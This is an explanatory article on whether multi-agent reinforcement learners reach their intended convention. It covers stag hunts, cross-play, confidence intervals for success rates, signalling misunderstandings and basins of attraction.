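# Do learning agents trained together reach the convention they were meant to learn?

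## What a convention is, and why joint learning can miss the intended one

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each member of a group does best to follow as long as the others do, although another pattern could have worked. For example, people drive on the right in the United States and on the left in Japan. Neither side is inherently better, but a driver who uses the wrong side for the country risks a head-on collision. Philosophers commonly cite money and language as other examples.

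Computer programs that learn side by side, which researchers call agents, also settle on conventions. They learn by trial and error to play games, steer robots or exchange messages, and the field that studies groups of them is multi-agent reinforcement learning. The designer of a group usually intends it to reach one particular convention, or any of a set of acceptable ones, but training can produce a different outcome. The agents may agree on a convention that gives them all less reward, or one that outsiders cannot follow, or they may reach the intended convention and later drop it.

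### Coordination games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. For example, when two drivers meet on a narrow road, each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. This is a coordination game, in which the players have more than one way to combine their actions for mutual benefit. The actions need not be identical. When a phone call drops, one person should call back and the other should wait.

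A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. In a third equilibrium, each driver picks a side by tossing a coin, and they crash half the time. Neither driver can gain by changing strategy alone, because both sides are equally risky when the other driver picks at random.

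The philosopher David Lewis built an account of convention on these ideas in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis called a regularity in a recurring situation a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible outcomes, and everyone wants everyone to conform so long as all but one do. There must also be an alternative regularity that people would want in the same way if it prevailed. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

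Common knowledge is a lot to require of a neural network, and some philosophers think Lewis required too much of people as well. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned another that worked as well with similar effort. This looser definition suits learning agents because it doesn't require them to have beliefs about alternatives. For these agents, the accident is the random numbers used in training.

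### The stag hunt

Driving on the left and driving on the right have equal payoffs, but in many coordination games one equilibrium has a higher payoff than another. The standard example is the stag hunt, from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters must all stay at their posts to catch a deer while a passing hare tempts each of them away. In *The Stag Hunt* (2001), the philosopher Brian Skyrms gave the two-player version the following payoffs, listed for the hunter who chooses the row.

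| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, since one who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. It is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, since one who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning it gives everyone more than any other equilibrium does. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, meaning it is safer for a player who is unsure what the other will do. If the other hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is better only if p is above 3/4. A player who thinks both actions equally likely expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare.

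John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced both terms, also gave a test for finding the risk-dominant equilibrium in games of this size. For each equilibrium, they multiply what one player would lose by deviating alone by what the other would lose by doing the same. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Here that is hare, with a product of 3 × 3 = 9, compared with 1 × 1 = 1 for stag.

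Trust is harder in a bigger group. If all ten hunters must hold their posts, and each of the other nine does so independently with probability p, hunting stag is the better choice only when p⁹ is above 3/4, which requires p to be above about 97%. David Hume had noticed the same problem with draining a meadow, which two neighbours can agree to do but a thousand cannot.

Some games turn into stag hunts when players repeat them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Skyrms gave the dilemma a 0.6 chance of continuing after each round and allowed two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then always defect. On average, two conditional cooperators earn 7.5 each and two constant defectors earn 5 each. When the two types meet, the cooperator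 earns 4 and the defector 7. Each strategy is now the best reply to itself, and constant defection is the safe one.

Philosophers dispute whether hunting hare is a convention. Seumas Miller pointed out that it fails Lewis's definition, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does and so has no reason to want the other to hunt hare too. Under the looser definition, both patterns are conventions. That definition is more useful for asking which of the two a group of learners will reach.

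### How agents learn together

An agent in reinforcement learning has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After acting, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. In the stag hunt, the payoffs are the rewards, and the policy is one number, the probability of hunting stag.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They estimate how the expected reward would respond to a small change in each parameter of the policy, and take a small step in the direction that raises it. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, write the step for a whole group as

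φₙ₊₁ = φₙ + αₙ v(φₙ),

where φ holds the parameters of all the agents, α is the step size, and v stacks the agents' gradients, each taken on that agent's own expected reward with respect to its own parameters. In the stag hunt this is easy to do by hand. If one agent hunts stag with probability x and its partner with probability y, the agent expects 4xy + 3(1 − x), and the slope of this in x is 4y − 3. With a partner at 50% the slope is −1 and the agent learns to hunt hare. With a partner at 80% the slope is 0.2 and it learns to hunt stag.

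A Q-learning agent instead keeps an estimate Q of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes chooses at random to explore. After each reward r, it moves its estimate for the chosen action a fraction α of the way towards the result. For a game of one round, the update is Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)). In longer tasks, the agent adds its highest estimate for the next situation to r, usually at a discount. While two Q-learners explore the stag hunt by choosing stag or hare with equal probability, their estimates for hare approach 3 and their estimates for stag hover around 2, so they hunt hare when they begin to act on those estimates.

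In independent learning, each agent applies such a rule to its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. In self-play, a single learning procedure controls all the players and improves them together. Researchers also use "self-play" for a test in which agents play with the partners they trained with. A run is one complete training from one random starting point. The random seed, a number, fixes the starting policies and later chance events, so two runs that differ only in their seed can reach different conventions.

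Independent learning uses methods made for one agent in a fixed world. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is exactly right if the other agents stay as they are and wrong once they learn too. If two policy-gradient learners, A and B, hunt stag with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, A's slope is 4 × 0.8 − 3 = 0.2, so A shifts towards stag. B's slope is 4 × 0.5 − 3 = −1, so B shifts towards hare, and faster. B soon falls below 3/4, A's slope turns negative, and both end up hunting hare. A's early steps were correct for B's policy at the time, but that policy then changed. Many algorithms have the same problem with stored experience, because they reuse old records of play with partners who have since changed.

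### Three ways to miss

The group may settle on a worse convention. Two agents who hunt hare earn 3 each when they could have earned 4 each by hunting stag, and longer training does not help. With a partner who never hunts stag, the slope is −3, so each further step moves the agent back towards hare. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe such inefficient equilibria as the main problem of self-play in cooperative games, and many researchers have tried to steer learners towards equilibria with higher payoffs.

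A group can also learn a convention that is as good as any other but fails with partners trained separately. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that swerve to avoid each other. In each training run, the robots settle by chance on all swerving left or all swerving right, and either works perfectly within that run. Robots from separate runs crash half the time. This problem doesn't show up in the rewards from a single run, so detecting it requires cross-play, a test that pairs agents from separate runs. The success of self-play in chess, Go and poker doesn't show that it will work here, because all optimal policies are interchangeable in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not in cooperative games.

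Designers could avoid the crash by sharing a seed, but those who work separately usually can't. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of playing well with a new partner at the first meeting. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a version in which designers can agree on a learning rule but not on seeds.

The remaining way to fail is to reach the intended convention and then lose it. Agents that are still learning keep making some random choices, and their partners may change. Hunting stag is the best reply only while the partner hunts hare less than a quarter of the time, whereas hunting hare is the best reply until the partner hunts stag more than three quarters of the time. Errors therefore break the better convention, hunting stag, more easily than the worse one. Skyrms reports that a large population whose players occasionally make random errors moves back and forth between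 the two conventions, but spends almost all its time hunting hare when errors are rare.

Fixing one failure can leave the others in place. Learners that reliably find the convention with the highest payoff may still swerve to different sides when either side would work equally well, and a pair that hunts stag together at the end of training may no longer do so a month after deployment.

### Convergence and success

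Training converges when the policies stop changing, but even this is not certain. Garrido-Merchán cites a 2003 theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no smooth, memoryless learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game when agents don't know each other's payoffs.

Existing convergence proofs may hold only when agents start near an equilibrium. For policy gradients, Angeliki Giannou and colleagues proved in 2022 that agents who start close enough to a suitably stable equilibrium will reach it. As Shcherbinin and colleagues stress, the result doesn't establish which equilibrium agents reach from an arbitrary start. They therefore add a criterion W that scores each stable equilibrium, and they count an equilibrium as a target if its score is at least some threshold τ. If W is the total payoff, the stag equilibrium scores 8 and the hare equilibrium 6, so a threshold of 7 leaves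 stag as the only target. The criterion is used to judge runs, not to update the agents, so a pair that learns to hunt hare can satisfy every condition of a convergence theorem and still count as a failure.

The designer has to choose W, and the payoffs do not always determine which choice is best. Driving on the left and driving on the right give the same total payoff, so the designer has to look outside the game, at which side people already drive on. In other games, payoff, fairness and robustness may favour different equilibria. Shcherbinin and colleagues treat the choice between them as a question of values and leave it open.

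### Where the problem arises

Hu and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles from several manufacturers, which have to deal with each other daily in situations new to all of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes two AI models, one trained to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other trained on an Indian convention of moving left. Each rule works among drivers who share it, but the two models can fail to coordinate when they meet.

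Whether warehouse robots need a convention depends on who chooses their moves. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a central scheduler sees the whole floor and chooses every robot's move, so the robots need no convention of their own. If the network is unreliable and each robot has only its own sensors, the choice among equilibria becomes the main obstacle.

Language-model agents can talk to each other, which helps them coordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that as language models improve, there will be fewer settings where agents fail to coordinate because they can't communicate. The exceptions are split-second decisions and cases where communicating takes too many resources. Communication helps less when agents' interests diverge, as when two of them negotiate a contract and each has private information. Garrido-Merchán also notes that nobody has characterised the strategies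 available to language-model agents, so an equilibrium computed over a sample of prompts may reveal little about how they would behave under other prompts.

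## Stating the target and measuring how often training reaches it

To find out how often training succeeds, a designer needs a test that sorts finished runs into successes and failures. The right test depends on what the designer wants from the convention.

One target is the equilibrium with the highest payoff. In a stag hunt, a run then succeeds if both agents learn to hunt stag, which can be checked from their rewards alone. In larger games, where nobody knows the highest payoff in advance, Garrido-Merchán recommends comparing the agents' reward with what a central planner achieves in the same game. Another target is one particular convention among several with equal payoffs, such as keeping left. The test then has to record which side the agents use. The designer may also want agents that can work with an outside group, such as human drivers or another company's robots. Testing this requires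 partners from that group or realistic substitutes.

Whether a training run counts as a success depends on the target. Suppose a designer trains ten pairs of agents on the driving game, and five pairs end up keeping left and five keeping right. Every pair earns the maximum reward, so all ten succeed if the target is any convention that avoids crashes. Only the first five succeed if the designer wanted them to keep left, and only the other five if they have to share the road with people who keep right.

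### The probability of entering the target region

Shcherbinin and colleagues turn this kind of test into a probability. Their criterion W and threshold τ pick out a target set of stable equilibria, as described above. Around each equilibrium φ* in the set they draw a ball, the certified attraction region, from which ordinary policy-gradient learning is sure to reach φ* if its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Everywhere in the ball, the learning direction v has to point at least partly towards φ*. In symbols,

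⟨v(φ), φ − φ*⟩ ≤ −μ‖φ − φ*‖²

for some positive number μ. The target region B is all of these balls together. The reliability of a learning algorithm A is then the probability that its parameters lie in the target region after T steps:

p(A, T; W) = Pr(φ_T ∈ B).

The stag hunt is small enough to work this out by hand. For the stag equilibrium, the left side of the inequality is 8ab − a − b, where a and b are the probabilities that the two agents hunt hare. This is negative at every other point within about 0.35 of the equilibrium. A pair that each hunt stag 80% of the time are 0.28 away, so they have entered the certified region. A pair that hunt stag 100% and 60% of the time are 0.4 away and don't count yet, although they would go on to learn stag. The certified region is smaller than the basin of attraction, so this test can miss runs that would later succeed.

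The probability depends on the algorithm, the number of steps, and how the experimenter draws the starting policies. Two algorithms' success rates are comparable only if the number of steps and the method of drawing starting policies match. Agents that enter the region may still leave it if their partners later change, so persistence requires separate tests.

With neural networks, experimenters can't see where the regions lie, so they usually judge a run by its final behaviour, such as how often the agents cooperate. The cut-off they choose could affect the result. Shcherbinin and colleagues repeated their main stag hunt comparison with five cut-offs between 0.78 and 0.86, and the same methods did better each time.

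### Why average reward misleads

Suppose that each agent earns 4 in six of ten stag hunt runs and 3 in the other four. The average is 3.6, even though no agent earned that amount. The average would also be 3.6 if each agent hunted stag about 91% of the time in all ten runs. The success rate is 60% in the first case but could reasonably be 100% in the second, since every pair has learned to hunt stag and makes only occasional mistakes. The median can also hide failures, since it is 4 whether six runs succeed or all ten do.

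A few extreme runs can also dominate an average. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained several methods on Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents, with 25 runs each. The method with the highest average reward, 4.77, takes account of how other agents learn. Its median reward was zero, because one run scored 117 and the other 24 scored about 2 in total. A standard method averaged only 3.10 but learned to cooperate in more of its runs, so a designer who could do only one run might well prefer it.

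Plotting every run separately reveals these patterns, and there are also formal tests for them. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a set of twenty games that mix cooperation and competition, Pant and Yu (2026) use Hartigan's dip test to check whether a set of numbers has more than one peak. They run the test before making a claim about the mechanism behind a result.

### How many runs are enough

A few training runs without a failure are weak evidence that training is reliable. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For ten runs, this chance falls to 5% when f is about 26%, so ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% takes about 59 runs without a failure, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 299. If even one run fails, more runs are needed to rule out the same rates.

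Many experiments use far fewer than 59 runs. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained most of their methods four times on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Even if all four runs succeed, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. They used so few runs because each run of the two-player game took more than 40 hours on a graphics processor, so 59 runs would have taken more than 2,300 hours.

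When some runs succeed and others fail, researchers report a confidence interval around the success rate. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is

p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. As D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out, this interval shrinks to zero width when every run succeeds or every run fails. Ten successes in ten runs would then imply that failure is impossible.

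The Wilson interval, published in 1927, avoids this problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives the derivation. A true rate θ belongs in the interval if the observed rate is at most z standard errors away from it, with the standard error calculated from θ itself rather than from p. This gives the condition

(θ − p)² ≤ z²θ(1 − θ)/n.

The two ends of the interval are the solutions of the corresponding quadratic equation:

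(p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ± z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²).

For ten successes in ten runs, the Wilson interval goes from 72% to 100%. This allows a failure rate of up to 28%, rather than 26%, because the interval allows for error in both directions. The interval goes from 31% to 83% for six successes in ten runs, and from 50% to 69% for 60 in 100. Shcherbinin and colleagues found that ordinary policy gradients succeeded in 27 of 100 runs on their version of the stag hunt, which gives an interval from 19% to 36%.

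D'Oro and colleagues report that the Wilson interval works well with as few as three trials. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) reports, however, that small samples bias it towards one half. With six successes in ten trials, for example, its centre is 57% rather than 60%.

The number n must count training runs, not test games. Forkel and colleagues scored each trained group over 5,000 games of Hanabi. That measures one group's score very precisely, but all 5,000 games reflect whatever convention that one run happened to reach. D'Oro and colleagues describe a similar mistake in tests of agents that operate computers. An agent's results on different tasks in the same app tend to be correlated, so an interval that treats them as independent is much too narrow.

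A low success rate may be tolerable if the designer can recognise a good run. With a success rate of 27%, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is about 96%, and the designer can keep that one. D'Oro and colleagues accept this kind of scoring for computer programs, because an evaluator can test several candidates in isolation and pick one that works. They reject it for agents whose failed attempts change the system they are working on. A designer who trains agents in simulation can usually test runs in isolation, but selecting by reward works only if successful and failed runs earn different rewards, so it would not separate the left-driving pairs from the right-driving ones.

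### Cross-play

Researchers use a cross-play matrix to find out whether separate runs agree. For a two-player game, the entry in row i and column j is the average reward when the first agent from run i plays with the second agent from run j. The diagonal contains the self-play scores, and the other entries are cross-play scores. The self-play–cross-play gap is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other entries.

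For the ten driving pairs, every diagonal entry is 1. Each run agrees with four of the nine others, so average cross-play is 4/9, or about 0.44, and the gap is about 0.56. If the designer sorts the runs by side, the matrix shows two blocks of ones, one for each convention, with zeros everywhere else.

The gap can be very large in harder games. Forkel and colleagues trained agents on Hanabi (maximum score 25) using a standard policy-gradient method with only a small bonus for randomness. They obtained the following averages.

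| Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

Groups of four or five agents that were not trained together score almost nothing. The self-play column alone doesn't show this failure, because its scores are about the same for any number of players.

However, a small gap doesn't prove that training succeeded. If every stag hunt run ends with both agents hunting hare, the self-play and cross-play scores are both 3 and the gap is zero. Agents that have learned nothing also have a small gap. Researchers therefore need to report both scores as well as the gap.

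Confidence intervals for cross-play are easy to get wrong because the entries are not independent. Ten runs provide 90 entries off the diagonal, and each run appears in 18 of them, so one unlucky run lowers a fifth of the entries. Forkel and colleagues show that the average over all the entries is still unbiased, but the standard error that researchers usually calculate from them is biased.

Their alternative is to use each run only once. For a game with n players, they train m × n groups and divide them into m sets of n. Each set gives one cross-play score X, averaged over the ways of assigning the players to seats. The m scores are independent, so the usual formulas apply:

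mean = (1/m) Σ Xⱼ, standard error = √(Σ (Xⱼ − mean)² / (m(m − 1))).

With ten driving runs, this leaves five independent pairings. If two of the five match, the Wilson interval for the matching rate is 12% to 77%. Treating all 90 entries as independent would have given an interval of roughly 34% to 55%, which is too narrow for ten runs.

Using each run only once requires many more runs for the same apparent precision. Forkel and colleagues went back to the older formulas for their main Hanabi results, partly to save computing time and partly to allow comparison with earlier papers. Their standard error of 1.89 for the two-player cross-play score of 15.45 is therefore unreliable, though it is hard to attribute a gap of nine points to that.

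### Do different implementations agree?

Zero-shot coordination is meant for designers who work separately, but researchers have almost always tested it with a single program run with different random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this test is adequate. They tested Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary choices between equivalent options, in Yokai, a cooperative game designed for research on zero-shot coordination.

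The researchers created 22 implementations by varying details that a written description might leave open, such as the network type, starting weights, number of layers and learning rate schedule. They trained each one eight times, producing 176 policies. They discarded the half of the implementations whose self-play scores averaged below 5, so that they wouldn't mistake weak play for a clash of conventions.

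Among the 11 that remained, average cross-play was 4.89 between runs of the same implementation (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 between runs of different implementations (4.75 to 4.94). Changing the implementation therefore made no measurable difference beyond the effect of changing the seed. Both averages are below the self-play cut-off of 5, so agents still did somewhat worse with agents they had not trained with than with their training partners.

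Wolski and colleagues used the estimator that pairs each run only once. In one of their implementations, three of the eight runs were much weaker than the others. If every run had played with every other, those three would have appeared in 18 of the 28 pairings, and three bad runs would have looked like 18 separate pieces of evidence against the implementation. The researchers also found that cross-play scores tend to form clusters, so a handful of runs can miss a cluster.

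The result supports the usual practice, but only for one game, one underlying learning algorithm and Other-Play. The implementations came from a single team that varied its own code, and independent teams might differ in ways this team did not think of. A designer who follows the written description could also end up with an implementation like those in the discarded half, which fail to play well even with themselves.

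### Agreement with an outside group

Good cross-play among a designer's own runs doesn't guarantee compatibility with anyone else. Ten runs that all learn to drive on the left have perfect cross-play, but they would collide with other drivers in the United States. The direct test is to measure reward with partners from the outside group who took no part in training. If the score is poor, the designer needs to find out which conventions differ, because the score doesn't show that.

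*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures conventions in Hanabi more directly. For each card played, Fukushima and Puphal calculate the exact probability that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. If the average calculated probability is 30% but only 5% of plays fail, the "convention gap" is 25 percentage points. A positive gap suggests that players read more into the hints than their literal meaning, although it can also arise if partners choose to give hints about playable cards.

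They compared 425 games played by people with games played by agents at five levels of training. Agents at the lowest level learned to take hints literally, and those at each higher level could read more into them. The gap was 26 points for the people and 22 for the most advanced agents. Much of the difference came from hints that point to a card other than the one they describe. After such a hint about colour, the gap was 61 points when people played a card and 14 when the most advanced agents did.

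Those agents still scored higher on average than the people, 24.2 to 18.5. The groups used different conventions, which could not be seen from the high scores within each group. The human players came from an online community that publishes and teaches its own system of hints, so agents that matched their play might still confuse a casual player.

### Reward without shared meaning

Agents can even misunderstand their own training partners and still earn the full reward. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which a sender sees whether the environment's state is red or green and sends a signal to a receiver. The receiver can't see the state and chooses one of two actions. Both agents get 1 if the action suits the state and −1 if it doesn't. The sender never sees the action, and neither agent knows beforehand which action suits which state.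 Agents take both roles over time.

Suppose agent A sends signal 1 when the state is red, and agent B learns to respond with the action for red. When B is the sender, B may send signal 1 when the state is green, and A learns to respond with the action for green. Communication works perfectly in both directions, although A and B use signal 1 for different states.

To detect successful misunderstandings, in which both agents earn the reward but the sender's intent is not met, the researchers measured how often that intent was met. It was met if the sender would have chosen the same action as the receiver had it received that signal. They also gave each population an alignment score for how similarly its members interpret the signals. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Agents learned over 10,000 rounds in the first phase, then had to deal with new partners in a second phase of the same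 length.

| First phase | Reward | Alignment | Intent met | Change in second phase | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.49 | A newcomer joins | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all interact | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | A newcomer joins | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two never interact | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.50 | Those two start to interact | 0.71 |

The rewards at the end of the first phase are almost identical, which is misleading. The average of 0.49 for two agents is also misleading, because the sender's intent was met almost always in about 40% of the repetitions and almost never in another 40%. When a newcomer joined, the pairs with a shared code coordinated with it, but the pairs with opposite codes did not, because A and B sent it the same signal with opposite meanings.

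A third agent in the first phase prevents the problem for the same reason. If C receives signals from both A and B and has one rule for interpreting them, A and B have to use the same code. The same applies when A or B is the receiver, so all three agents end up with one code for both sending and receiving. But if A and B interact only with C, the agents can keep using one code for messages to C and another for messages from C. Extra agents alone don't prevent the problem, since populations of four that were split into two groups, with interaction only between the groups, also developed misunderstandings in about half of the repetitions.

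Some common tests of communication would not detect this. Garrido-Merchán recommends measuring positive signalling, which means that messages depend on what the sender observes, and positive listening, which means that messages affect what the receiver does. A pair with opposite codes would pass both tests. The newcomer test also differs from ordinary cross-play, because the newcomer has thousands of rounds to learn the code. Two populations that each have a consistent code could fail in cross-play because they assigned the signals differently.

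Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a shared code requires at least three agents who all interact with one another. For a system that needs only two agents, they suggest training with a third and removing it afterwards. The pattern also held in games with unequal rewards and in games with three states and three actions. All of these games were small and used only artificial agents, so they don't show whether three is enough for a mixed group of people and machines.

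## Predicting from the payoffs which convention learning will favour

Measuring a success rate can take dozens of training runs, but a designer who knows the payoffs can often estimate it beforehand. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given learning rule leads to that equilibrium. If training starts from a random point, the probability of reaching the equilibrium is the probability that this point lies in its basin.

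### The basins of the stag hunt

With the payoffs used so far, hunting stag pays more only if the partner hunts stag with probability above 3/4. In the simplest case, members of one large population meet in random pairs and gradually switch to whichever action pays more. The share hunting stag then grows until everyone hunts stag if it starts above 3/4, and shrinks to zero if it starts below. If the starting share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the whole population ends up hunting stag in 25% of runs.

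Two separate learners succeed only half as often. Suppose they hunt stag with probabilities x and y, and both follow the plain gradient in very small steps. The probabilities then change at the rates

dx/dt = 4y − 3 and dy/dt = 4x − 3.

Adding the two equations, and then subtracting one from the other, gives

d(x + y)/dt = 4(x + y − 1.5) and d(x − y)/dt = −4(x − y).

The difference between x and y shrinks, while their sum rises if it starts above 1.5 and falls if it starts below. The line x + y = 1.5 therefore separates the two basins. The possible starting points form a square with sides of length 1, and the stag basin is the corner triangle where x + y is greater than 1.5. Two of the triangle's sides have length 0.5, so its area is 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125, and two learners with independent, uniformly random starts reach stag 12.5% of the time.

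Parametrising the policy differently moves this boundary. Neural networks usually give each action a score and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Because learning changes the scores, a probability near 0 or 1 moves very slowly. If two agents start out hunting stag 95% and 40% of the time, their probabilities sum to 1.35, so the plain gradient takes both to hare. With softmax, the first agent stays near 95% long enough for the second to learn to hunt stag, and both end up at stag. If the starting probabilities are again uniformly random, the stag basin grows from 12.5% to about 20% of the square.

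The payoffs still limit what changing the learning rule can do. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, consider agents who hold beliefs about each other and choose the best reply. If both start above the threshold they reach stag, if both start below it they reach hare, and otherwise the outcome depends on the learning rule. For independent, uniformly random starts and a threshold of 3/4, both agents start above it 6.25% of the time and below it 56.25% of the time. Any rule that moves each agent towards its better action will therefore reach stag between 6.25% and 43.75% of the time.

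A new neural network often gives its actions similar probabilities, so the convenient assumption of uniformly random starts often doesn't hold. Two agents that both start near 50% are well inside the hare basin, so almost every run is likely to fail.

When the boundary is hard to derive, researchers can estimate it by running the learning rule from every point on a grid. Shcherbinin and colleagues did this with a 21 × 21 grid for their stag hunt, and the share of points that led to cooperation matched the 27% success rate given earlier. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026) studies a version in which each hunter chooses how strongly to commit to the stag. Plain gradient learning reached stag from 36 of 81 starting points and hare from the other 45.

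The learning rate can also change the size of a basin. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses a relative of Q-learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent can learn to cooperate until the other defects. At any learning rate, the basin of this convention covers between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting points. For some payoffs, the basin is larger when agents update their estimates gradually than when each new result completely replaces the old estimate, provided they care enough about future rewards and explore rarely enough.

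### Payoffs that agents never receive at equilibrium

Peysakhovich and Lerer give a general formula for the threshold. Call the risky action A and the safe action B. Let a be the payoff when both agents choose A, and d the payoff when both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets c and the one who chose B gets b. A stag hunt in their sense has a > b ≥ d > c, and A is the better choice when the partner chooses it with probability above

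p* = (d − c) / (a + d − b − c).

With a = 4, b = d = 3 and c = 0, this gives 3/4 as before. The payoffs b and c affect the threshold even though agents never receive them once both follow the same convention. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's example, two stag hunters earn 2 each, a forager always earns 1, and a lone stag hunter loses g because the stag gores her. The threshold is (1 + g)/(2 + g), which is 50% when g is 0, 75% when g is 2 and 90% when g is 8. A designer who compared only the payoffs at the two equilibria would miss this difference, because g does not change them. In symmetric games like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin.

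Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the prediction on policy-gradient learners, training 100 pairs for 2,000 rounds at each value of g. The agents chose at random 5% of the time so that they never stopped exploring. Learners trained only on their own reward often failed to reach the better convention, and how well they did depended on g. Prosocial agents, whose reward includes part of the partner's payoff, coordinated better. The paper's curves are not success rates, because they average behaviour over the 100 pairs.

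In three larger games on a 5 × 5 grid, learners again settled on equilibria with less coordination as the risk rose. In one, agents could collect plants for 1 point each or step onto a moving stag. If they reached the stag together, each gained 5 points, but a lone hunter lost g points. In another, a young plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 points to each agent, so an agent gained from waiting only if the other waited too.

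The plant-growing game also showed a limit of predicting from payoffs. Changing how long plants stayed young left the payoffs of both equilibria unchanged, but it changed the proportion of policies that amounted to waiting. The design of a neural network can also make some policies easier to find than others, an effect Peysakhovich and Lerer left out of their analysis. For large games, the threshold therefore helps predict which changes will make success more or less likely, but it is a poor predictor of the exact success rate.

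### More hunters

Adding agents can shrink the stag basin drastically. The ten hunters described earlier each needed every other hunter to hold their post with a probability of about 97%. For five hunters who must all hold their posts, the threshold is the fourth root of 0.75, or about 0.93, so a single population that starts with a uniformly random share playing stag would reach stag about 7% of the time.

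Five separate learners are far less likely to succeed. At least one of them must have four partners whose probabilities of hunting stag multiply to more than 3/4. Otherwise all five shift towards hare from the first step, and each further step makes stag less attractive. With independent, uniformly random starting probabilities, less than 0.12% of runs meet this condition, and only those runs can reach stag. A designer who tests a method only on pairs could easily miss this problem.

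### The climbing game

Agents can move away from the best outcome even when their interests are identical. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) showed this with the climbing game, in which both agents receive the same payoff. One agent chooses the row and the other the column. The last column of the table gives the row agent's average payoff when its partner chooses at random.

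| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

The best outcome is 11, but agents that are still exploring rarely receive it. The row agent's first action averages about −6.3 because the partner usually chooses something else, while its third action averages about 1.7. The column agent's three actions average −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore come to prefer their third action and earn 5.

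They don't stay there, because while the column agent keeps choosing column 3, the row agent finds that row 2 pays 6 instead of 5. Once the row agent has switched, the column agent finds that column 2 pays 7 instead of 6. They are now at an equilibrium that pays 7, and either agent would lose by switching alone. To reach the payoff of 11, both would have to switch at about the same time, since an agent that tries it alone gets −30. Claus and Boutilier observed this sequence in a run of 2,500 interactions between Q-learners.

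This failure is an example of relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent prefers an action that does tolerably well with many partner actions over one that is best with the right partner action. Q-learners are prone to it because they keep one estimate per action, averaged over everything the partner does. If the column agent chooses columns 2 and 3 equally often, row 1 is the row agent's best reply only when the column agent chooses column 1 more than about 61% of the time.

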